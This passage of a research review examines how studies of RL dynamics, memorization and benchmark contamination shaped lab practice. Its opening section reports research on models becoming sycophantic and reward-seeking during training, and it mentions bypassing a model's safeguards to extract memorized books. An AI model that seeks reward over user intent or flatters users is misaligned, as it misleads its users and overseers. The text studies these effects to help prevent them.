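Suppose 20% of a model's answers show a trait, and one step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2. The probability of the other answers must then be multiplied by 0.95 to keep the total at 1. The covariance is $0.2 \times 1.2 - 0.2 = 0.04$, so the trait rises to 24%. If no answers show the trait, the covariance is zero and this process can't create it. Shapira and colleagues' formula for sycophancy is a special case in which a single large step takes the starting model to the optimum.

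Soubki and colleagues tested the equation by training Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was right. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the model became sycophantic, following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. The equation's estimates closely matched the measured change.

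In December 2026, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for the same problem. Teun van der Weij and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, designed it to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

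Training in many environments can favor reward-seeking over habits that each work in only one. Suppose each training update multiplies the weight of a successful strategy by 1.01, and a lab runs 1,000 updates. In each environment, reward-seeking starts out 1,000 times rarer than a habit that works only there. If the lab trains in one environment, all 1,000 updates strengthen both strategies equally, so reward-seeking remains 1,000 times rarer. If it divides the updates evenly among 100 environments, each habit is strengthened by only 10 updates, while reward-seeking is strengthened by all 1,000 and ends up about 19 times more common than each habit.

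*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical toy model, in which enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start.

### What would a lab change?

If the prediction is right, labs face an awkward choice, because they want varied training to make models more capable. Kutasov and colleagues also found that variety helped alignment. When they added tool descriptions and more complex system prompts to some of their safety environments, the model improved faster on the blackmail scenario and similar tests, even though it never needed the tools.

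The two findings are compatible. Trying to do what the user wants also works in every environment, so variety could favour that strategy as much as reward-seeking. Which strategy training favours depends on how common each is at the start and on whether the grader ever rewards something the user wouldn't want. If the grader always rewards exactly what the user wants, both strategies earn full reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. Højmark and colleagues warn that adding more environments may therefore fail to remove reward-seeking once a model has learned it.

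A lab that accepted this theory would put more effort into fixing flawed graders before adding environments. It would also try to give the model good motives before reinforcement learning begins, as Anthropic does with its constitution documents, though the toy model suggests that enough variety could outweigh those motives. It could also track unwanted traits throughout training, as Soubki and colleagues recommend, rather than testing only the finished model. Some of the tools for this exist. Anthropic has identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits such as "evil", and has used them in small open models to find training data that would change a model's character.

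Van der Weij and colleagues published their framework on 3 December 2026, too late for its publication to have influenced any current model. OpenAI has already studied the idea that good behaviour might spread as bad behaviour does. It used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic conversations that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction, in fields including health, law and engineering. The model improved broadly on alignment tests. The training setup was realistic, but the research result doesn't establish that OpenAI has changed how it trains the models in ChatGPT.

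OpenAI didn't release its data, so Samyani and Jozdien built their own for *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) to replicate the result. They succeeded with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open OpenAI model, which also became harder to corrupt with prompts assigning it a harmful persona. The gains were much weaker in two other models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic data wasn't good enough to improve those models, and that newer models have less room to improve.

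## Did the study of memorization change training data and training methods?

Memorization happens mostly in pretraining, unlike reward hacking, which arises in reinforcement learning. A model may later reproduce text it has memorized, such as someone's phone number or whole pages of a novel.

### Why would an accurate model need to memorize?

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data contain many rare cases, a program must memorize some of them to come close to the best possible accuracy. Machine learning courses, by contrast, usually treat memorization as the opposite of learning.

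Suppose a program learns to name animals from 1,000 photographs, and 100 of them are each the only example of their kind, such as an owl seen from behind. Fifty of these kinds each make up 0.1% of all photographs, and the other fifty are freak images that will almost never recur. Memorizing the labels of the first fifty could raise accuracy on new photographs by up to five percentage points. The program can't distinguish the two groups, because it has seen each kind only once. Since memorizing a freak image does almost no harm, its best policy is to memorize all 100.

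Feldman counts a label as memorized if the program probably gets it right when the example is in the training data and probably gets it wrong otherwise. The theorem puts a price on failing to do this:

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{opt} + \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the program gets wrong}], \qquad \tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

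Here opt is the lowest achievable error, $n$ is the number of training examples and $\alpha$ is how common a kind is. A singleton is an example whose kind appears once in the training data, and $\tau_1$ is how common such a kind is on average. In one of Feldman's examples, 50,000 training examples come from 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow a power law. About 17% of the examples are singletons, and a program that doesn't memorize them makes about seven percentage points more errors than the best one, which errs about 15% of the time. (Singletons also set the floor under hallucination in Kalai and Vempala's theorem.)

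*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) tested the theory on images. Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of classifiers, each on a random 70% of a dataset, and compared those trained on a given picture with those trained without it. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3. Removing those pictures lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. They also found 1,462 test pictures that the classifiers recognized noticeably more often because of a memorized training picture. For 1,298 of them, only one training picture had this effect, as the theory predicts.

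The theory is therefore right about these datasets, though the gap between 3.4 and 2.6 points is modest. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far the result extends to more typical data. The theorem is also about labels. A chatbot may need to remember an author's birthplace, but the theorem does not show that it must remember the exact wording of the page that contained the fact.

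### How much do language models memorize?

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave models the beginning of a passage from their training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. Most of the models came from the GPT-Neo family, which ranges from 125 million to 6 billion parameters and was trained on the Pile, a public dataset.

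In a sample weighted towards repeated passages, a model ten times larger memorized 19 percentage points more of the passages. The largest model completed 33% of them when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. The models seldom reproduced text that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the rate rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) similarly found that the rate at which a model generates a passage rises faster than the number of copies.

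Some text is so predictable that a model can complete it without having seen it. To allow for this, Carlini and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. From a random sample of the Pile, they estimated that the 6-billion-parameter model had memorized at least 1% of the dataset.

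These trends held within a family of models but not across families. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that overlapped with the Pile, and the 66-billion-parameter version memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. A lab therefore can't determine its own model's memorization rate from Carlini and colleagues' curves.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, asked how much a model could store in total. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from storage. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token and 704 bits in all. If someone could use a trained model's predictions to encode a sequence in 200 bits, the model has stored the other 504. The researchers added up the stored bits across the whole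 dataset. As the dataset grew, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other experiments give different figures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for networks that memorized random labels. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2 for one adapter, a small set of parameters that fine-tuning adds to a finished model. The figure evidently depends on what the network stores and how researchers measure it. The finding that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters has held up better.

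At 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest Llama 3 model could store about 29 billion bits. That is about 0.002 bits for each of the roughly 15 trillion tokens it was trained on, so it can't have memorized most of its data. But it could still store more than 70,000 whole novels, if a novel has 130,000 tokens and each takes about 3 bits to store once the model has learned English. The danger therefore depends on which texts the model stores, and that depends largely on how often each text is repeated in the training data.

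Morris and colleagues found support for this in experiments on real text. They removed duplicates with unusual care, and as the dataset grew, the models came to complete training passages no more often than passages they had never seen. The models could still complete some passages because the text was predictable, not because they had memorized it.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication was the first of the remedies to spread. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence about wedding design 61,036 times in C4, a popular web dataset whose creators had already removed some duplicates. The team, mostly at Google, built two tools. One finds every run of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once and deletes the extra copies. The other searches for nearly identical documents, such as travel advertisements that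 differ only in the city.

Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the second tool compares short signatures computed from each document's word sequences. If two documents share a fraction $s$ of their sequences, the tool flags them with probability

$$1-(1-s^{20})^{450}$$

The probability of flagging a pair of documents is 99.5% when they share 80% of their sequences and 1.6% when they share 60%. A slower check then confirms or rejects each flagged pair.

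Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on each version of C4 and used them to generate 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a token as copied if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens found in the training data.

| Training data | Copied tokens after one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-identical documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
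| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication also shrank the datasets by up to 19% and removed test passages that had leaked into the training data. The smaller datasets saved more money in training than deduplication cost, and the models trained on them predicted new text at least as well.

Deduplication works less well for the most widely copied text. Carlini and colleagues tested the same models and found that removing repeated passages cut memorization from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages with fewer than 35 copies. It made no difference for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the tools miss copies with small changes.

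By 2022, deduplication was close to standard. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reviewed every publicly known language model larger than the open model it describes. All but GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 either used some form of deduplication or were described in too little detail to tell. The models that used it included DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Meta was still removing repeated lines from the training data for Llama 3 in 2024.

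Research on memorization was only part of the reason labs deduplicated their data more thoroughly. It showed that simple deduplication missed many duplicates, and it produced free tools for removing them. But the creators of C4 were removing duplicates before Lee and colleagues published, and a lab that cared only about cost and quality would have had enough reason to adopt the better tools. Labs also repeat text on purpose when they think it is good. OpenAI gave extra weight to high-quality sources for GPT-3, and Google's data mixture for Gemma 2, an open model from 2024, could include a single document up to seven times. Labs seem to put quality first when repeating text would improve a model but removing duplicates would better protect privacy.

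### Training with differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the finished model. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced it in 2006 for releasing statistics about confidential data. A training method $A$ satisfies it if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any set of outcomes $O$,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in O] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in O] + \delta$$

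If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the model comes out much the same whether or not the example was in the training data, so the model can't reveal much about it.

Labs do this by changing each training step. Normally, the computer calculates how to adjust the parameters to improve predictions on a batch of examples, then applies the average adjustment. In private training, it calculates a separate adjustment for each example and shrinks any that exceed a fixed size. This is called clipping, and it stops unusual examples from having too large an effect. The computer then adds up the clipped adjustments, adds random noise to hide whether any particular example contributed, and applies the result.

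Google used this method for the entire pretraining run of a 1-billion-parameter model in *VaultGemma* (2025). The privacy guarantee has $\varepsilon$ at most 2 and $\delta$ at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Including a given sequence in the training data can therefore make any outcome at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) times more likely, plus an added probability of at most $\delta$.

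Training with privacy took a lot of computation. The noise in each parameter was typically 0.61 times the clipping limit. Across a billion parameters, that adds up to a random push about 19,000 times as long as the limit. A batch of 1,000 sequences can't produce a combined adjustment longer than 1,000 times the limit, so the noise would be at least 19 times as long as the adjustment. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences and made 100,000 updates, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. By the $6ND$ rule, this took over half as much computation as training Gopher, which has 280 times as many parameters.

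The resulting model scored about as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma, 1B (private) | Gemma 3, 1B | GPT-2, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, easy science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a passage continues | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy doesn't account for the whole gap. But the proportional loss was largest on general knowledge, which fits Feldman's theory, since a model that can't depend on any single example will struggle to learn facts that few documents mention. Feldman had already used the theory to explain why private training lowered image recognition accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, which look much alike, but from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, which vary more. *The Privacy-Hallucination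 Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also links privacy to an increase in hallucination.

In return, Google found no memorization when it tested VaultGemma on about a million training passages, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some. The formal guarantee is narrower than that result might suggest, because it treats each copy of a sequence separately. For a sequence that occurs seven times, $\varepsilon$ can rise to 14, and $e^{14}$ is over a million. Differential privacy therefore protects a secret that appears in one email much better than song lyrics that appear on hundreds of websites.

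Theory directly influenced a lab in the case of VaultGemma. Chiyuan Zhang, who tested Feldman's theory and worked on both Google memorization studies, was one of the model's technical leads. The team also fitted a scaling law for private training, partly modelled on Chinchilla's, and it predicted the final loss to within 1%. But Google released VaultGemma to encourage research, and described it as the largest open model trained privately from the start. No frontier lab is known to have trained its main model this way. A lab would need a strong reason, such as training on medical records, to accept such a large drop in quality.

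### Leaving tokens out of the loss

A cheaper remedy prevents a model from learning long passages word for word while letting it learn what they mean. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the training loss. The model still reads these tokens as context for the ones that follow, but it never practises predicting them:

$$L_{\text{goldfish}} = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i} G_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

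$G_i$ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for the rest, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens kept. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each omitted token from general patterns in language, and one wrong prediction usually makes the rest of the output diverge from the passage.

Small chances of error add up over a long passage. A model that predicts each memorized token with 99.9% probability will recite 256 tokens perfectly about 77% of the time. If training had omitted every third token, and the model predicted each of those with 95% probability, it would succeed only about 1% of the time.

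The same tokens must be omitted from every copy of a passage, or the model will eventually learn the whole passage. Hans and colleagues therefore choose each omitted token by a fixed calculation on the 13 tokens just before it, which gives the same result wherever the passage occurs. If the calculation used too few tokens, the model might never learn a common phrase. With seven, for example, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and" with "Power".

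In the harshest test, a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorized 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss, which left a quarter of the tokens out of the loss calculation. In a more realistic test, with 2,000 documents repeated 50 times among 20 billion tokens, the goldfish models recited little more than a model that had never seen the documents. About 81% of failed recitations first went wrong at an omitted token, as the explanation predicts. The goldfish models still learned from the text, since adding Wikipedia articles to the training data raised scores on one reading test as much as it did with the ordinary loss.

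This result is compatible with Feldman's theory. A model may need to memorize rare facts, but it can do so without being able to recite the documents that contain them.

When the method omits a quarter of the tokens, a lab needs about a third more text to train on the same number of tokens. An outsider can still often tell whether a document was in the training data. The method also works poorly on models that have already been trained. *Democratizing AI* (2025) applied it while continuing to train models with 70 and 405 billion parameters. The method greatly reduced memorization, but the larger model's memorization rate still rose slightly, probably because the model had already learned the omitted tokens in its original training.

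Switzerland's public Apertus project used the goldfish loss for a full pretraining run, training models of 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The developers omitted only 2% of tokens from the loss, so they gave up very little training. A rate this low prevents recitation only if the omitted tokens are hard to guess. By the calculation above, the model would have a 60% chance of reciting 256 tokens if it guessed each omitted token with 95% probability, but only about a 2% chance if it guessed each with 50% probability.

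*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested the goldfish loss at the 2% rate on books that models had seen 128 times. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, most of the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model's recitations scored above 0.95, while those of models trained with the goldfish loss stayed below 0.4. The goldfish models' benchmark scores were as good as the ordinary model's or slightly better. Hernández-Cano and colleagues also found that the method suppressed recitation in Apertus after 128 exposures.

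Apertus is one of the clearest cases of adoption in this field. The goldfish loss was proposed more than a year before the model came out, and the developers cited the proposal, used its formula, and gave copyright and privacy as their reasons. They didn't choose it to save money, since omitting tokens doesn't reduce the cost of training. But the project's aims were unusual. Its developers wanted a model that complied with the EU AI Act, so they also excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from text collected before the sites opted out. Their advisers included Florian Tramèr, who worked on Carlini and colleagues' measurements. No commercial frontier lab has announced that it uses the goldfish loss.

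### Books, songs and the courts

Copyright holders have put more pressure on commercial labs than privacy advocates have. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society, over song lyrics. The court treated the model's memorized lyrics as copies. The judgment was open to appeal.

In July 2026 the same court ruled for GEMA against Suno, a company that generates music. *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (The Freelance, 2026) reports that Suno infringed copyright, according to the court, both by memorizing songs in its model and by reproducing them in its output. The court compared the model to an MP3 file, which also stores music imperfectly. *Klage der Gema* (Rath, 2026) reports that Suno must pay damages. The court's reasoning contradicts a British ruling in a case brought by the picture agency Getty.

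The disagreement matters for training. If only the output infringes, a lab can protect itself with a filter that blocks long quotations. If the stored copy infringes too, the lab has to keep the model from memorizing the text.

Two studies from 2026 tried to measure how much book text commercial models have memorized. One of them, *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper et al., 2026), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. With its safeguards bypassed, Claude reproduced as much as 95.8% of one book nearly word for word. All four models are now well behind the current ones, so the figure doesn't apply to the models labs sell today.

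A second study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85 to 90% of some books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, disputes that number. The usual standard for proving memorization is a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, but the study counted five-word matches, which can easily occur by chance. It also had no control for estimating how many matches were coincidences. Cooper accepts that the study's longest matches, which ran to hundreds of words, were genuine. People considering lawsuits had contacted Cooper about using the study as evidence.

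Cooper and other colleagues had earlier recovered an entire Harry Potter novel from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Meta had deduplicated its training data, so deduplication evidently isn't enough to prevent a model from memorizing a book that many websites copy and quote.

### Did labs change training or hide the text?

Commercial labs rely at least partly on controls that leave the memorized text in the model. Hans and colleagues say that training a model to behave as a chatbot makes it much less likely to recite, and that some companies have added measures after training to avoid lawsuits. Such controls are inexpensive, and a lab can adjust them without retraining. They can also allow quotations that users are entitled to, such as a famous line from a speech. But a filter that looks for exact matches will miss a slightly altered copy, and anyone who downloads an open model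 can run it without the filter. Ahmed and colleagues' results show that safeguards on commercial models can also fail.

Lawsuits also give labs a reason to be careful about what they admit. In a footnote to the memorization section of the VaultGemma report, Google says it does not mean that a model "contains" its training data in the sense of holding a copy.

Some evidence suggests that training itself has changed. Google reports that memorization has fallen with each generation of its ordinary Gemma models, and attributes this to changes in their architecture and training recipe. It doesn't say which changes were responsible or whether it made them to reduce memorization. Some of the decline could be a side effect of labs training small models on far more text per parameter than they did in 2022, which they do mainly because small models are cheaper to run. Experiments by Morris and colleagues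 suggest that this alone would reduce how much of an average document a model can store.

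## Did the study of memorized test questions change benchmarks?

Language models can memorize test questions, as they can other text such as novels. Many benchmarks are on public websites, often with their answers, so labs can collect copies of them when they scrape the web for training data.

Suppose a model has memorized the answers to a share $c$ of a benchmark's questions and can answer a share $a$ of the rest through its own ability. Its measured score is

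$$m = c + (1-c)\,a$$

A model that has an ability of 60% and has memorized 20% of the questions scores $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6$, or 68%. It would rank above a competitor with an ability of 65% and no contamination. The inflation, $c(1-a)$ for a memorized share $c$ and ability $a$, shrinks as ability grows, so the same 20% would add only one point to the score of a model with an ability of 95%. The formula assumes that the memorized questions are of average difficulty and that seeing one question doesn't help with the others.

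### Detecting a memorized order

Outsiders can rarely search a lab's training data. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for whether a model trained on a benchmark's questions that doesn't require access to that data. Benchmark makers usually publish their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that trained on the published file may have memorized the order too, and will then give it a higher probability than a shuffled one.

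If the model has never seen the file, nothing distinguishes the published order from a random shuffle. Rank it among 99 shuffles by the model's probabilities, and it is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places, so it has a 1% chance of coming first. In general, if $h$ of $k$ shuffles are more probable than the published order, the significance level is

$$p = \frac{h+1}{k+1}$$

A researcher who reports contamination only when $p$ is at most 0.01 will wrongly flag no more than 1% of clean models. This holds for any kind of model, provided the published order is arbitrary. Because very small values of $p$ would require a huge number of shuffles, Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into pieces, compared each piece's published order with the average of its shuffles, and ran a standard t-test on the differences.

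They checked the method by training a 1.4-billion-parameter model on text that included ten test sets. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, it began to detect test sets at about four copies. They also audited four open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little evidence of contamination.

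The test needs the model's probabilities for long stretches of text. Anyone can compute these for an open model, but a commercial lab has to provide them for a closed one. The test also detects only word-for-word copies, and it can miss those. *Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) reports that the test flagged only a few of several models deliberately contaminated for the study. The test can also raise false alarms when a benchmark's questions aren't in an arbitrary order, and Oren and colleagues suspected this in at least 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files.

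Outside evaluators have used the test. *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a multilingual comparison, reported contamination in several open models with 7 billion parameters, and *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) applied the test to medical questions. Labs have less use for it because they can search their own data. NVIDIA searches its data and also probes the trained model, but it uses a different method for the probe, CoDeC, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

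### Writing the exam again

A more direct approach is to write a new test of the same difficulty and see whether scores fall. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this at Scale AI for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. People wrote 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models.

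The comparison is only fair if the two tests are equally hard, so the team checked this in several ways. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two models trained on text from before GSM8K's release each scored about the same on both tests.

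The worst models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and those of the French company Mistral did worse at almost every size, while the leading models of 2024 barely dropped. The leading models may still have been contaminated, because memorization adds less to a strong model's score. By the formula above, a model that scores 78% on the old test and 70% on the new problems has memorized about 27% of the old test. Memorizing the same share would add only 1.3 points for a model that can solve 95% of the problems without memorization. Zhang and colleagues also leaned towards ability as the explanation for the small drops. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

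Memorization didn't explain all of the drops. Scores tended to fall further for models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability, but the correlation was only 0.36. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers had trained on similar problems or chosen the version of their model that scored best on GSM8K, either of which can inflate a score even if no questions leaked.

### Why did OpenAI abandon SWE-bench Verified?

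SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 software bugs from public Python projects. OpenAI created it in August 2024 by having engineers screen an older benchmark, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it urged other developers to do the same.

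One reason was faulty grading. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions or checked for features missing from the task description. These roughly 82 flawed tasks made up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that hadn't memorized the answers would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%.

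The other reason was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. OpenAI published striking examples but didn't report how often this happened, so nobody can use its results to estimate $c$.

The two faults made each other worse, because a model trained on a project's history can pass an unfair test that an equally skilled model without that training would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the task description didn't specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

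OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. The Center for AI Safety moved its public dashboard to SWE-Bench Pro as developers adopted it, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. That kind of leak happens during the test, so evaluators can prevent it by deleting the history.

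In September 2026, OpenAI's table of coding results for GPT-6 Astra included neither benchmark. NVIDIA still reported both in October.

### Recent questions and secret questions

A benchmark can also add questions that are newer than a model's training data. LiveCodeBench, for example, records the release date of each programming problem so that evaluators can choose problems newer than the model's data. This protects the score only if evaluators choose those newer problems. For its October 2026 report, NVIDIA used 454 problems dated from August 2024 to May 2025.

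ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because models might have learned about older vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a second version of the benchmark, which it built from vulnerabilities from the previous three months.

| Model | ExploitBench | Version from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
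| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Astra's gap would mean that it relied on prior knowledge for about 61% of the older vulnerabilities if the two versions were equally hard, but the new version may well be harder. OpenAI warns that some vulnerabilities in the new version may not allow the required attack, so even a perfect model might not reach 100%. A limit on the number of turns also lowered Sol's score, which rose to 11.5% under looser limits. The new set has only 20 vulnerabilities, so each counts for five percentage points.

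Zhang and colleagues could largely rule out a difference in difficulty because they compared human solve rates and tested models that predated GSM8K. OpenAI reported no such check, so the drop doesn't measure contamination. The comparison between the models is more informative, since Astra also leads by a wide margin on vulnerabilities that neither model probably saw in training.

Another defence is to keep test questions secret. Scale AI withheld GSM1k and promised to release it by June 2025, or sooner if three unrelated open models reached 95%. Testing a commercial model still meant sending the questions to the company that ran it, so Scale also held back a few problems to detect a leak. OpenAI now recommends privately written tests, such as its own GDPval, which uses tasks from people's jobs. But outsiders can't check a secret test for errors, and OpenAI's two audits suggest that errors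 are common.

### Do labs' filters catch paraphrases?

Labs were removing test questions from training data before most of this research. For GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI searched the training data for 13-word sequences that also appeared in a benchmark. Similar matching was still the main method in practice five years later, according to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025).

Even simple filters can fail. An early version of the tool for *Olmo 3* missed one reading benchmark because of a processing error and mishandled another. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), an open family of models, developers scanned their data for 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 whose results they report. They acknowledge that the scan can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

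Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how much such filters miss. They searched Olmo 3's post-training data and 1% of its pretraining data for duplicates, which they defined as items that would teach a model to solve a test question, even if worded differently. Every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the contest site CodeForces. The team then applied the filters described for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, and none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

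The study's definition is broad. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. A lab that deleted them all would remove ordinary programming knowledge.

Still, a few duplicates can raise scores substantially. The team fine-tuned models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were rewritten questions from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that had no duplicate in the training data. In related experiments, scores on similar benchmarks mostly didn't improve, though the comparison tests were imperfect. Leaked questions can therefore raise scores on the rest of a benchmark too, an effect the simple formula leaves out.

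Some developers have begun to screen training data for reworded benchmark questions. NVIDIA's pipeline for Nemotron 3.5 shortlists training samples that resemble a benchmark question in wording or meaning, and a language model then judges each sample against the question it resembles. In a trial on disguised questions, including paraphrases and translations, the judge detected 87.5% of those from one benchmark and 79.1% from another, with one false alarm. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, or 0.09% of its post-training data, which matched 6% of the benchmark questions. *TrajLong* (2026), a project on training agents, also screens for rephrased test material.

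NVIDIA cites a 2023 study by Yang and colleagues for the point that word matching misses paraphrases. NVIDIA's filter is a specific change that followed the research, so this is a fairly clear case of adoption, although it took about three years. K2-Horizon came out a month later without such a filter.

### Who benefits from a clean test?

A company that publishes a test has a reason to keep models from memorizing the questions, because a test that every model has memorized can't be used to rank them. The company can also act alone, by writing new questions or hiding the old ones. But a lab that thoroughly filters test questions out of its training data may lower its own scores while its competitors keep theirs.

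Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, found large differences between labs in how much of a test their models could reproduce. They gave four open pretrained models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base produced other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, including a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%.

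Qin and colleagues then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. These drops overstate how much memorization raised the scores, since a model might have solved some of the recited questions anyway.

| Benchmark | Recited by ERNIE | Reported score | Recited questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
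|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 96.3% | 100.0 | 3.7 | 100% (6 questions) |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.6 | 14.2 | about 97% |
| GSM8K | 80.1% | 91.2 | 17.2 | about 86% |

ERNIE may have memorized some of these other questions too, so the last column isn't a clean measure of ability. ERNIE's true scores probably lie between the last two columns.

Labs have one selfish reason to filter test questions out of their training data. NVIDIA points out that it uses benchmarks to monitor training and choose between versions of a model, so contamination can lead it to release a worse one. A lab therefore has reason to filter out the tests it relies on internally, but much less reason to filter out an old public benchmark that it uses only for advertising.

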